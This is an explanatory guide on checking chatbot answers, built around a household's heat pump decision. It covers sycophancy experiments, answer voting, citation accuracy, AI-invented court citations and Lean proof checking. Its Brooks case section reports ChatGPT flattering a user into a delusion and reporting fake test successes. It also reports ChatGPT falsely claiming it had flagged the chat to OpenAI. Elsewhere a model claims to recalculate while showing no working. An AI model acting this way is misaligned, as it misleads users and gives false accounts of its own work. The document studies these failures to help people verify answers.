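| Qwen3-8B, academic subjects | 1,024 tokens | 70.5% | 43.1% | 12.6% | +3.8 points |
| OLMo-2 7B, school science | 1,024 tokens | 76.6% | 36.8% | 12.8% | −1.2 points |

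The loss in the last row is small enough to be due to chance. The first two rows show that Qwen3-8B corrected far more mistakes when it could work through the question again. A user who asks for a one-word confirmation doesn't let the chatbot do this.

In the second row, the model answered 1,000 questions. When challenged, it corrected about 127 wrong answers and changed about 89 right answers to wrong ones. About 168 wrong answers stayed wrong. Someone who didn't know the subject would see an answer change without knowing whether it had improved.

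By Lee's formula, asking raises accuracy only if a is below c ÷ (c + k), which is about 77% for the second row. If a chatbot were right 95% of the time and corrected 43% of its mistakes, it would have to abandon fewer than 2.3% of its right answers for the question to help on average. Current chatbots may well abandon right answers that rarely, but we can't tell from Lee's rates, because the models tested had at most 8 billion parameters and Lee switched off the reasoning mode of those that had one.

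A chatbot's apology doesn't show that it has found a mistake. On the academic questions, OLMo-2 7B opened about 80% of its longer replies with a concession such as "You're right", but abandoned only 19.7% of its right answers.

### What a second look can repair

Asking a chatbot again gives it no new facts, so it may correct a mistake in division but not an outdated tariff. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, tested small models on short factual questions, where a wrong answer usually means that the model lacks the fact or recalls the wrong one. Further requests corrected two of 81 Qwen2.5-7B answers that were still wrong after one request to answer again. When the user stated the correct answer, the model adopted it in 75–95% of cases, depending on the wording.

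The models also adopted plausible wrong answers that the user suggested. Someone who asks "Isn't the seasonal performance more like 4?" may therefore get a new table based on 4, whether or not that figure is right for the house.

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, compared such suggestions with bare challenges in eleven commercial models, most of them without visible reasoning. In their first test, on 240 short moral dilemmas, they measured how much more often a model changed its verdict after the user's remark than when they repeated the same request without it. A user's fairly confident opposing opinion raised the rate by 38.1 percentage points for GPT-5 mini, while a mild challenge raised it by only 4.7. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the challenge had the larger effect, 21.7 points compared with 13.1. Neither remark had much effect on Claude Opus 5. A chatbot that keeps its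 answer when a user asks "Are you sure?" may therefore still change it when the user states an opposing opinion.

The second test was a calculation with a known answer, in which two numbers changed over many rounds. Under most kinds of challenge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out new working in 70–91% of its replies, compared with 15% when it was not challenged. About 85–94% of the replies with new working ended on the correct side. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without recalculating, and it abandoned right answers more readily than wrong ones. In one example, it said it was recalculating but showed no working and gave a new, wrong value. The household should therefore look for new working after a challenge and give little weight to a changed answer without it.

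### Sycophancy over several messages

Pressure from a user can build up over a conversation. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) used a model to play users who insisted on a claim, appealed to their own experience or kept asking for the answer they wanted. Each conversation had five user messages and five replies, and they used another model to judge whether the chatbot gave unwarranted agreement, praise or advice.

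Eight recent models failed in 26.2% to 64.4% of the 390 conversations that tested for sycophancy. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, and GPT-6 Astra failed in 27.4%. Of the failures the judge identified, 94% came after the first reply. These rates don't represent everyday use, because the researchers designed the scenarios to provoke sycophancy and, where they could, kept versions that another model had failed. About two-thirds of the failures were mild enough to fix by removing one clause from the answer.

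An instruction to put accuracy first cut the failure rate to 3.1% for GPT-6 Astra and 7.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but it also made the models colder. In a separate set of 110 conversations, Gemini 3.8 Flash failed to respond properly to what users had shared about themselves 41.8% of the time, up from 5.5% without the instruction. A third instruction, which asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth, avoided the extra coldness but left more sycophancy, at 8.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 24.9% for Gemini. A cold reply may bother someone asking about a frightening diagnosis more than someone asking about boiler costs.

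Companies measure sycophancy too. According to *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), Anthropic's audits gave Opus 5.5 an average of 1.60 and Opus 5 an average of 1.77 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The audits looked for unprompted excessive praise, agreement or apology, so they don't show how the models respond to pressure like that in Pulipaka and colleagues' test.

### The Allan Brooks case

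In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Ontario, asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi. Over the next 21 days, he came to believe that he and the chatbot had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting banks and governments. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that the conversation lasted 300 hours. Brooks had not finished high school and could not judge the formulas. He had doubts and asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, but it reassured him every time.

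Brooks also asked for proof. ChatGPT began by writing real programs to break codes, but when these made little progress, it reported successes that had not happened. He had what looked like test results, but they came from the same conversation as the claim.

Milton (2026), in *Man vs. Machine*, describes Brooks's two attempts to get a second opinion from Google's Gemini. The first time, Brooks asked a leading question about his theory, and Gemini replied that if it worked, his mind would be almost without precedent. By 24 May, none of the experts he had contacted about his latest claims had replied, which troubled him. That day he opened a new Gemini conversation and described the discovery neutrally, as a hypothetical. Gemini replied that the chance of it being real was "extremely low (approaching 0%)". Brooks passed each chatbot's replies to the other for about half an hour, and ChatGPT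 eventually replied that the discovery was not real.

Switching to another company's chatbot may have mattered less than starting a new conversation and wording the question neutrally. The New York Times gave excerpts from the ChatGPT conversation to Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked each to write the next reply. Both responded much as ChatGPT had, wherever in the conversation they started.

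ChatGPT followed its admission with another false claim, telling Brooks that it had reported the conversation to OpenAI for review. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, asked the company about this and learned that ChatGPT had no such ability.

Brooks had no history of mental illness. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the transcript saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features, but his therapist did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) reports that Brooks has sued OpenAI, which called the lawsuits by him and others "an incredibly heartbreaking situation".

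*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. A model labelled the messages, and the researchers checked a sample. They found markers of sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages and delusional thinking in 15.5% of the users' messages. Many participants came from a support group, so the study cannot show how often such cases occur. The labels can also apply to ordinary conversations, so the 80% figure doesn't show that sycophancy caused the delusions.

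OpenAI has since trained ChatGPT, with help from more than 170 clinicians, to recognise distress and avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs, and has added reminders to take breaks (*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, 2025). It estimates that responses falling short of its own standards became 65% less common in difficult conversations about mental health. It also estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, though this does not mean that the chatbot caused them. A later update lets ChatGPT take account of warning signs of suicide, self-harm or harm to others from earlier conversations, but does not cover delusions (OpenAI, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, 2026).

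These cases involve extraordinary claims and very long conversations, and they say little about the risk of asking a few questions about heating costs.

### Asking again in a new conversation

A new conversation removes the chatbot's earlier answer, which would otherwise influence the next one. Huang and Zhang measured this influence with dilemmas on which a model's verdict varied between attempts. They put the model's less common verdict into the conversation and asked again without challenging it. The verdict then changed only 53% as often as it would have if the earlier verdict had no influence. When the conversation also contained reasons for the verdict, the figure fell to 37–40%.

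Written working can make a chatbot less likely to correct a mistake in the same way. In the calculation test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was less likely to give up a wrong answer after a challenge that gave no reasons if the conversation contained the faulty working that led to it. A household that copies the whole heat pump table into a new conversation and asks whether it is right would therefore lose much of the benefit of starting again.

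Starting a new conversation will not correct errors that the model makes in every conversation. When Tran asked the model the questions behind the 81 persistent errors in a new conversation, it got none of them right. A new conversation is most likely to remove errors that come from the original conversation, such as an old cost table that the chatbot failed to update.

In a new conversation, ChatGPT may also draw on information from earlier chats. The memory feature that allows this was on by default when the New York Times reported on Brooks, but users can turn it off. Someone who wants an independent answer should do so first.

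If the new answer assumes a seasonal performance of 3.4 instead of 3.0, the household will have found the figure that matters. If it assumes 3.0 again, the household has learned very little, because the same model may tend to produce that number.

### Comparing several answers

A user can also ask the same question in several new conversations and take the most common answer, a method called majority voting or self-consistency. It relies on wrong answers differing from one another. Suppose a chatbot answers a question eight times and gets it right three times. The right answer wins if the five wrong answers are all different, but loses if four of them are the same.

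Althoubi measures this with a collision index, the probability that two wrong answers picked at random are the same. If n is the number of wrong answers and n_a is how many times a particular wrong answer a appears, then:

collision index = sum over wrong answers of n_a(n_a − 1) ÷ [n(n − 1)]

The index is 0 if all the wrong answers differ and 1 if they are all the same. If five wrong answers split three and two, the index is (3 × 2 + 2 × 1) ÷ (5 × 4) = 0.4. The three right answers in the example would then tie with the most common wrong answer.

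Reasoning makes wrong answers coincide more often. In the September 2026 study, Althoubi had two sizes of Qwen3 answer 1,171 mathematics, science and general knowledge problems eight times each, with reasoning switched on and off. The index rose in all ten comparisons, which covered five sets of problems at each size. Here are three of them:

| Problems and model | Collision index, reasoning off | Collision index, reasoning on |
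|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH-500), 8 billion parameters | 0.379 | 0.509 |
| Mathematics (MATH-500), 32 billion parameters | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| Difficult science (GPQA-Diamond), 8 billion parameters | 0.650 | 0.771 |

When the models reasoned, the share of problems on which fewer than half of their answers were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6%. A reasoning model is therefore less likely to answer a question wrongly most of the time, but when it does, a vote is more likely to confirm the mistake.

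Voting also has less room to improve accuracy when single answers are already good. On one set of mathematics problems, using eight answers instead of one raised the accuracy of reasoning models by about 1 percentage point, compared with 3.5 points for models that did not reason. Each gain was about a quarter of what was possible. Althoubi also tried giving more weight to answers in which the model seemed more confident, but none of 280 combinations of method, model and problem set clearly beat a plain vote.

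A chatbot's answers to the same question can mostly agree and still be wrong. Althoubi cites work by Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the difficult science questions where more than 80% of its answers agreed. Part of that agreement came from the model's tendency to pick multiple-choice options in certain positions, which would not affect a question without options.

The household has no list of options, and its question depends on estimates, so counting recommendations would be of limited use. It would learn more by comparing the estimates each answer uses. If five answers assume seasonal performances between 2.8 and 3.6, the figure is uncertain, but even if all five assume 3.0, that figure may still be wrong for this house.

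### Asking another company's chatbot

A model from a second company can catch mistakes that come from the first model's particular training, but models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked among the wrong options at random, they would have agreed a third of the time on questions with four options, and less often on questions with more. Larger and more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

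The value of agreement depends on how often both models are wrong about the same question, as well as on how often they then give the same wrong answer. If b is the share of questions that both get right, e the share that both get wrong and s the chance that their wrong answers match, then:

chance that a shared answer is right = b ÷ (b + es)

The table uses the 60% figure for s and two extreme assumptions about where the errors fall:

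| | Each chatbot right 80% of the time | Each chatbot right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One answer alone | 80% | 95% |
| Two agree, errors fall on the same questions | 87% | 97% |
| Two agree, errors fall independently | 96% | 99.8% |

Results for real pairs of chatbots probably fall between those in the last two rows. If both chatbots get all the same questions wrong, the user gets a warning for only 40% of those questions, because the chatbots give the same wrong answer to the rest. Disagreement is more informative than agreement because it shows that at least one answer is wrong, though not which one.

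There is little direct evidence on how much a second chatbot helps users, since the browser experiment could not show that consulting more AI tools was what made people more accurate.

### Chatbots as fact-checkers

A user can give a second chatbot a single claim to check instead of the whole question. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test, led by Matthew DeVerna, of 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. The models were given more than 6,000 political claims and had to predict how PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had rated each one on its six-level scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The researchers scored the models with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives each rating equal weight.

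The models scored about 0.1 to 0.3 from memory alone. Reasoning raised scores by 0.06 on average. Web search helped OpenAI's models moderately, often because they found PolitiFact's own article or another credible source, but Google's models rarely cited anything relevant. When the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact's articles, the best score was 0.90, compared with 0.27 for the same setup without them.

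The low scores make the problem look worse than it is for everyday checking. The difference between "Mostly True" and "Half True" is partly a matter of judgement, and a model that chose the wrong one would lose credit even if it understood the claim. The high score overstates how much the summaries help, because they came from the organisation whose ratings the models had to predict. A model given a summary of the right article mostly had to recognise the verdict in it rather than work one out.

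Even so, the information supplied mattered far more than reasoning. Tran found a similar pattern in factual errors that remained after a second request. A retrieved sentence that contained the answer corrected 67–76% of them, while one that lacked it corrected at most 12% by the main scoring method. A second chatbot asked to check the household's tariff needs the supplier's current price list, and without it may only repeat a plausible figure.

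### Prompts that make the check more useful

The wording of a request can make a chatbot's second answer more independent or show the user what to check elsewhere. The household could use three prompts:

- In a new conversation, with the facts about the house but not the first answer: "What would each heating system cost per year, and which figures did you have to assume?"
- "What is the strongest objection a heating engineer could make to this calculation?"
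- "Which assumption would reverse the recommendation if it changed, and at what value?"

The first prompt, which hides both the earlier answer and the user's preference, has the best support. The evidence comes from Huang and Zhang's results and, more anecdotally, from Brooks's second attempt with Gemini. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* also cites work by Dubois and others, who found that phrasing a user's view as a question instead of an assertion substantially changed measured sycophancy.

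Asking for an objection gives the chatbot a reason to look for omissions, such as a gas standing charge missing from a household's calculation. But the chatbot will usually supply an objection even if the calculation is sound. The objection is useful if it names something the household can check, and how persuasive it sounds is a poor guide to whether it is right. A general instruction may help less. When Lee told a small model not to change its answer without a reason, the model abandoned right answers about as often as before.

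The third prompt turns a vague doubt into a number. In the heat pump example, if the household wants to recover the extra price within N years and leaves everything else unchanged, then:

seasonal performance needed = 3,000 ÷ (1,033 − 1,500 ÷ N)

The 3,000 is the house's yearly heat demand multiplied by the electricity price, and the 1,033 is the yearly cost of the boiler. To pay for itself in ten years, the pump needs a seasonal performance of about 3.4. If the household keeps its gas cooker, it also keeps paying the standing charge, and the pump needs about 3.8. The chatbot can do both calculations reliably, but the household has to mention the cooker and then ask an installer whether a pump could reach either figure in this house.

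## Checking against sources, calculations and people

A chatbot can calculate that the heat pump needs a seasonal performance of about 3.4 to pay for itself in ten years, but asking it again won't show whether a pump would reach 3.4 in this house. The household needs an outside check for that, and the right check depends on the kind of claim:

| Kind of claim | Outside check | Example | What the check can miss |
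|---|---|---|---|
| Fact with a cited source | Open the source and find the sentence | The grant page that the chatbot links to | The source may be wrong or out of date |
| Disputed fact | See what independent sources say about the claim and whoever makes it | Published figures for seasonal performance | Several pages may repeat one mistake |
| Calculation | Redo it with a calculator | 12,000 ÷ 3.0 × 0.25 | Wrong inputs |
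| Rule | Read the current official text | Whether the grant requires removing the boiler | How the rule applies to an unusual case |
| Something measurable | Measure or test it | Last year's gas use | Conditions may change |
| Mathematical proof | Run it through a proof checker | A proof of an open conjecture | Whether the formal statement is the intended one |
| Judgement | Ask a person who knows the field | Whether the radiators suit a heat pump | The person's own mistakes and interests |

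### Whether a citation supports the claim

Few chatbot answers in the published records contain a link. When an answer cites a source, the source may not exist or may not support the claim.

Invented sources seem to be rare in systems built for research. *BizSage* (2026) cites earlier studies in which language models working alone invented 14% to 95% of their citations. Its own audit found no invented works among 894 citations from the system it introduces, and only five from one competing system and two from another. But about 40% of the genuine citations from one of the competing systems came from unrelated fields.

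*OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested whether real sources supported what the models claimed. Three openly available models answered unsolved questions in biomedicine, and the researchers examined the 4,649 citations that led to an existing paper or record:

| Model | Real citations | Supported the claim | Partly supported it | Wrong paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 3,342 | 41.2% | 45.8% | 13.1% |
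| Qwen3.6 | 1,210 | 29.8% | 49.9% | 20.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 97 | 4.1% | 39.2% | 56.7% |
| All three | 4,649 | 37.4% | 46.7% | 15.9% |

Other models judged the citations, so the percentages are approximate. The overall share of wrong papers was 15.9% according to one judge model and 10.6% according to another. Sources are also harder to find for unsolved research questions than for gas tariffs, so a chatbot would probably do better on the household's question.

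The researchers found no sign that wrong citations were more common in answers that were otherwise poorly grounded, so a reader can't infer from a sensible answer that its citations are good. Partial support is also easy to overlook. For example, a page might report that heat pumps average 3.0 across a country, and the chatbot might cite it for the performance of a pump in this house. The reader has to find the relevant sentence in the source and compare it with the claim, including its date, place and conditions.

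Failing to find a source doesn't prove that the chatbot invented it. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers could not be traced. The current version withdraws that result and warns that errors in an automated audit can be mistaken for faults in the papers. If a link is dead, the reader should search for the exact title before dismissing the source.

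### Invented cases in court

When nobody opens the source, invented citations can end up in court filings. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public list of court decisions about filings that contained material invented by AI, mostly case citations. Vaquill (2026) reports that the list had 2,184 entries on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them from the United States. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the American total was 1,058 at the start of June, and people without lawyers accounted for about 60% of it.

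One entry from April 2026 concerns an American bankruptcy dispute in which people representing themselves cited three cases that did not exist and misrepresented a fourth. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* reports that American courts have ordered at least 24 people without lawyers to pay money for such mistakes since the second half of 2023.

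These totals include only the filings in which a court noticed an invented case. Nobody has counted the filings that used AI without mishap, so the totals don't show how often chatbots invent cases. Chatbots may also have helped many of these people. In Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions*, the federal judge Vera Scanlon describes better pleadings from people without lawyers, but also a brief that "seemed to make a lot of sense" and cited cases that did not exist.

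Searching a court database for the four cases cited in the bankruptcy filing would have shown within minutes that three were invented. Discovering that the fourth was misrepresented would have required reading the decision. Legal training does not remove the need to check, since lawyers account for the other 40% or so of the American entries.

### Lateral reading

Sometimes the source exists and supports the claim, but other sources disagree. Lateral reading means leaving a page to find out what independent sources have written about it and its publisher, instead of judging the page by its own content. Researchers developed the method by watching professional fact-checkers. If the household read on a website that heat pumps rarely exceed a seasonal performance of 2.5, it would open a new tab and find out who runs the site, because a company that sells gas boilers has a reason to prefer low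 figures.

*Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) combined 64 controlled studies of training people to assess sources. On average, training improved scores by 0.42 standard deviations, a small to moderate gain. Lateral reading had the largest effect of the four approaches compared. But the results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find anything from a small loss (−0.33) to a large gain (1.17). Training worked better when people practised on the open internet.

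The gains may not last without practice. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* describes a randomised trial with 2,666 German adults. Some learned lateral reading and others learned to search for a specific claim. Both groups became slightly better at telling good information from bad, though some improvements were too small to distinguish from chance. Two weeks later, the researchers could no longer detect a difference between the trained and control groups, because everyone had improved.

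### When searching makes people believe false claims

Simply telling people to search online can make them more likely to believe false news. In *Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase its Perceived Veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge recent news stories and encouraged some of them to search online first. In an experiment with 3,006 people, those encouraged to search were 19% more likely to rate false stories as true, according to Scimex's *Fact checking fake news may make you believe it*. Further experiments with other designs and topics gave similar results.

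The effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality pages. Aslett and colleagues suggest that these people had encountered "data voids", topics on which a search engine finds little reliable material. Unreliable publishers copy one another's stories and repeat distinctive phrases, so a reader who searches for such a phrase may find only pages that repeat the claim. Searching also made people more likely to believe true stories from low-quality sources, but did not consistently increase belief in true stories from mainstream sources.

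Searching does not always have this effect. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people watched misleading videos and then searched for information about them. After the search, their average rating of the videos' credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9. The pandemic was heavily covered, so their searches may have found better material than searches about a story published that week would.

A claim about a newly launched heat pump might fall into a data void if the only pages about it repeat the manufacturer's press release. A household could then search for independent tests, using different wording from the chatbot's and the manufacturer's. It should also check whether pages that agree rely on separate evidence.

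### Reading the evidence or a chatbot's explanation of it

A chatbot can read the sources and explain what they show, which saves time. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, measured what this costs in accuracy. They took 200 claims that other people had written to fool readers, half of them true, and had 80 participants judge 20 claims each. Some participants saw only the claim. Others saw ten passages from Wikipedia, or an explanation that ChatGPT had written from the same passages, which included its verdict. The table shows the share of claims that people judged correctly:

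| What people saw | All claims | ChatGPT's verdict was right | ChatGPT's verdict was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% | – |
| Ten passages | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.53 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.01 |

Overall, ChatGPT's explanations were as useful as the passages and took less than half the time. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people with no help at all. People who read the passages instead judged only 54% of those claims correctly. For about a fifth of all the claims, the passages lacked some of the evidence needed to check them, which may be why ChatGPT got some of them wrong.

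The model was GPT-3.5, whose verdicts were right only 78% of the time. If people responded to a better chatbot in the same way, and it gave the right verdict on a share a of the claims, then:

- accuracy with explanations = a × 87% + (1 − a) × 35%
- accuracy with passages = a × 79% + (1 − a) × 54%

People judge claims more accurately with explanations than with passages when a is above about 70%. At 95%, they would judge 84% of claims correctly with explanations and 78% with passages. A current chatbot's summary is therefore probably the better choice for most routine claims. When a claim could cost a lot of money or damage someone's health, the rare mistakes matter more, and reading the passages is worth the extra minute and a half. The 35% is imprecise because it comes from roughly 70 judgements by 16 people.

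Si and colleagues also tried showing people explanations for both sides, and explanations alongside the passages. Each made people less likely to follow ChatGPT's mistakes, but neither gave better overall results than the passages alone.

### Calculations, rules and measurements

Redoing a calculation is the easiest outside check and one of the most reliable. The household can type 12,000 ÷ 3.0 × 0.25 into a calculator and get 1,000 without knowing anything about heating. It should also check the units, because a price per kWh and a price per month can look alike in a table. Redoing the calculation won't show whether 12,000 and 3.0 were the right numbers to use.

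The household can check the chatbot's estimate that the house needs 12,000 kWh of heat against last year's gas bills. Multiplying the gas used by the boiler's efficiency gives the heat the boiler supplied. If the bills show 15,000 kWh and the efficiency is 0.90, the house used about 13,500 kWh of heat, or slightly less if some of the gas went to the cooker. An unusually mild winter would make the figure too low, so two or three years of bills are better than one.

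To check the grant's rules, the household should read the scheme's current official text, because chatbots, news articles and installers' websites may describe last year's rules. The official page may state conditions that the chatbot left out, such as the British requirement to remove the boiler completely. If the text doesn't clearly cover a case like the family's gas cooker, the household can ask the office that runs the scheme, preferably getting the answer in writing.

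### A proof that its finder could not judge

In April 2026, Liam Price, a 23-year-old in England with no advanced training in mathematics, used ChatGPT to solve a problem that had been open for 60 years. He could not judge the proof himself, so other people and a computer program had to check it.

The problem is number 1196 on a website that collects the questions of the mathematician Paul Erdős. It concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another, such as {2, 5, 9, 21}. Each set has a score:

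score = sum over the numbers a in the set of 1 ÷ (a × ln a)

In 1966, Erdős and two colleagues conjectured that the largest possible score approaches 1 as the smallest number in the set grows. Jared Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford, had proved an upper limit of about 1.399 but could not lower it to 1. The new proof shows that if every number is at least x, the score is at most 1 plus a constant divided by ln x. This bound approaches 1 as x grows.

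Price gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro in a single prompt, without knowing its history. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*, the model took about 80 minutes to find a solution and another 30 to write it up. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI* reports that Price thought the answer looked right and sent it to Kevin Barreto, a second-year mathematics student at Cambridge, who realised it was special and alerted experts. Lichtman called the raw proof "quite poor" and said it took an expert to work out what it meant. He and Terence Tao, of the University of California, Los Angeles, then shortened it.

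A company called Math, Inc. used its AI system to translate a version of the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematics. The translation is roughly 4,000 lines long, according to *LeanMarathon* (2026). In May, Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, including Price, Lichtman and Tao, published the result in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (2026), with proofs that the human authors had reviewed.

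Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that Price checks answers on his own by giving each solution to a new instance of the chatbot, asking it to check the work, and repeating this until the solution looks workable. This filters out some bad proofs, but by his own account he doesn't understand enough mathematics to verify what remains. Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, notes that chatbots used this way miss many errors and report some that don't exist.

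An earlier mistake shows why one kind of check may not be enough. At Christmas 2025, Barreto announced that he and Price had used AI to solve Problem 333, which they believed nobody had solved before. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. To catch the error, they needed to search the literature, because checking the logic of their proof could not have revealed whether the problem was still open.

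Price's success is also a poor guide to what an amateur should expect. heise online's *Creative solution* reports Tao's warning that people run AI models on these problems thousands of times and mostly report the successes. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 open problems chosen for their interest and difficulty, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved about two of them (3%). Someone who gets a plausible proof of a famous open problem should therefore assume it is probably wrong until an outside check shows otherwise. Price's proof went to people and a program that had played no part in producing it, whereas Allan Brooks's tests came from the same conversation as his theory.

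### What a proof checker guarantees

A proof in ordinary language can hide a gap behind a word like "clearly". In Lean, every step has to follow from stated definitions, earlier results and a few basic axioms. Lean's kernel, the part that checks this, rejects a proof with a gap however convincing it sounds. A person who can't follow the mathematics can still use Lean to check the proof.

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains how to rule out misleading results. A proof can contain the placeholder "sorry", which marks an unfinished part, or assume an extra axiom. A built-in command lists every axiom a proof uses, and only three standard ones should appear. The manual treats AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed as potentially deceptive, and recommends a stricter tool called comparator for them. Someone first writes the theorem in a separate, trusted file. Comparator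 then checks that the submitted proof establishes exactly that theorem and uses only permitted axioms. It can also recheck the proof with several independently written proof-checking kernels.

Even Lean, the strictest check, can show only that a statement has a proof, "not whether it is the intended statement". As the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* points out, anyone can write a complicated formula and name it "TheRiemannHypothesis", and Lean will not report an error if the formula expresses something else. If the statement isn't already in Lean's main mathematical library, a Lean expert has to confirm that it matches the claim.

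Such mismatches happen in practice, mostly by accident. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements written in Lean. Contributors have found and corrected 291 that did not match the intended mathematics. Some were mistranslated. In others, the original wording left out a condition that mathematicians take for granted, or the source itself was mistaken. When the AI system Aristotle proved Erdős Problem 124 in November 2025, the formal statement contained an unintended extra condition, which the proof turned out not to need. In a forum discussion recorded in *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had first asked for someone who knew the problem to confirm the formal statement.

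The wording of the original problem can also be unclear. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) recounts that the first AI proof settled one version of the problem, but it wasn't clear whether Erdős meant that version. After members of the website's forum agreed on the intended version, Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro to extend the argument to cover it, and the model did. Writing and reviewing the formal statement before anyone has a proof can reduce the risk of proving the wrong version. Mathematicians confirmed the recent counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, against a statement that was already in the *Formal Conjectures* collection.

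A proof checker such as Lean would not settle the heat pump question. Someone could write a Lean proof that the pump takes 45 years to pay for itself, but the proof would have to assume a seasonal performance of 3.0, and Lean cannot check whether the pump achieves that in the house.

### Asking a person

Some claims can't be checked against a text or a calculation. It takes someone who has handled similar cases to judge whether the existing radiators suit a heat pump, or whether a legal argument is likely to persuade a judge. People rely on expert readers even for mathematics. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes a test in which four AI systems produced 39 solutions to ten research problems, and at least two specialists graded each solution. For two of the problems, the referees judged at least one solution promising but in need of substantial human repair. An outsider can't tell whether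 a flawed argument can be repaired.

Experts have limited time, and AI increases the demand for it. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős website, told Quanta Magazine that people now post AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human has read or will read. A short, specific question is more likely to get an answer. The household could send the installer a question instead of the whole conversation: "What seasonal performance would you expect with our present radiators, and what would make it lower?"

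The person's interests also matter, and Goldman includes them in his list of evidence for judging experts. An installer who sells heat pumps may give an optimistic figure, so the household could ask what measurements it is based on, or get a second figure from an adviser who sells nothing. Asking can also be embarrassing, as it was for the students Pal and colleagues interviewed, but asking about one uncertain figure may be easier than admitting that you don't understand the whole answer.

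### What to check first

Nobody has time to check every line of a long answer. A simple rule compares what a check is likely to save with what it costs. Let p be the chance that a step is wrong, d the chance that the check would reveal the error, L the loss if the error went unnoticed, and c the cost of the check in money and time. Without the check, the expected loss is p × L. With it, the household pays c and still suffers the loss if the check misses the error, so the expected cost is c + p × (1 − d) × L. The check is worthwhile when the second amount is smaller, which means:

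check when p × d × L > c

To estimate L for the seasonal performance, suppose the real figure is 3.6 and a pump lasts 15 years. It would save 200 a year, or 3,000 in total, for an extra price of 1,500. Keeping the boiler because of a wrong figure would therefore cost the household 1,500. The other values in this table are rough guesses of the kind a household could make:

| Step and check | p | d | L | p × d × L | c | Worth checking? |
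|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal performance: ask an installer | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1,500 | 360 | 20 | Yes |
| Electricity tariff: read the latest bill | 0.2 | 0.95 | 800 | 152 | 1 | Yes |
| Arithmetic: use a calculator | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1,500 | 15 | 1 | Yes |
| Boiler efficiency: ask a heating engineer | 0.1 | 0.8 | 50 | 4 | 20 | No |

The arithmetic is almost certainly right, but checking it takes so little effort that the household should do it anyway. The figure for the boiler's efficiency is more likely to be wrong, but a modest error would not change the decision. If the efficiency were 0.85 instead of 0.90, the payback period would fall from 45 years to 17, which is still longer than the pump's life.

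Nobody knows p precisely, and a better chatbot would lower it, but the decision often doesn't depend on its exact value. Asking about the seasonal performance is worth 20 if the chance of an error is above 20 ÷ (0.8 × 1,500), or about 1.7%. For the boiler's efficiency, the chance would have to be above 50%. So the household should put most of its effort into estimating L, by changing each decisive assumption and seeing what happens to the recommendation.

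The rule assumes that a check never makes things worse, but the experiments on searching show that it can. Let f be the chance that a check wrongly persuades the household to reject a correct step, and M the resulting loss. Then:

check when p × d × L − (1 − p) × f × M > c

If f is 0.1 and M is 1,500 for the seasonal performance, the benefit of checking falls from 360 to 255. The check is still worthwhile, but a less reliable source, with a higher f, could make it useless.

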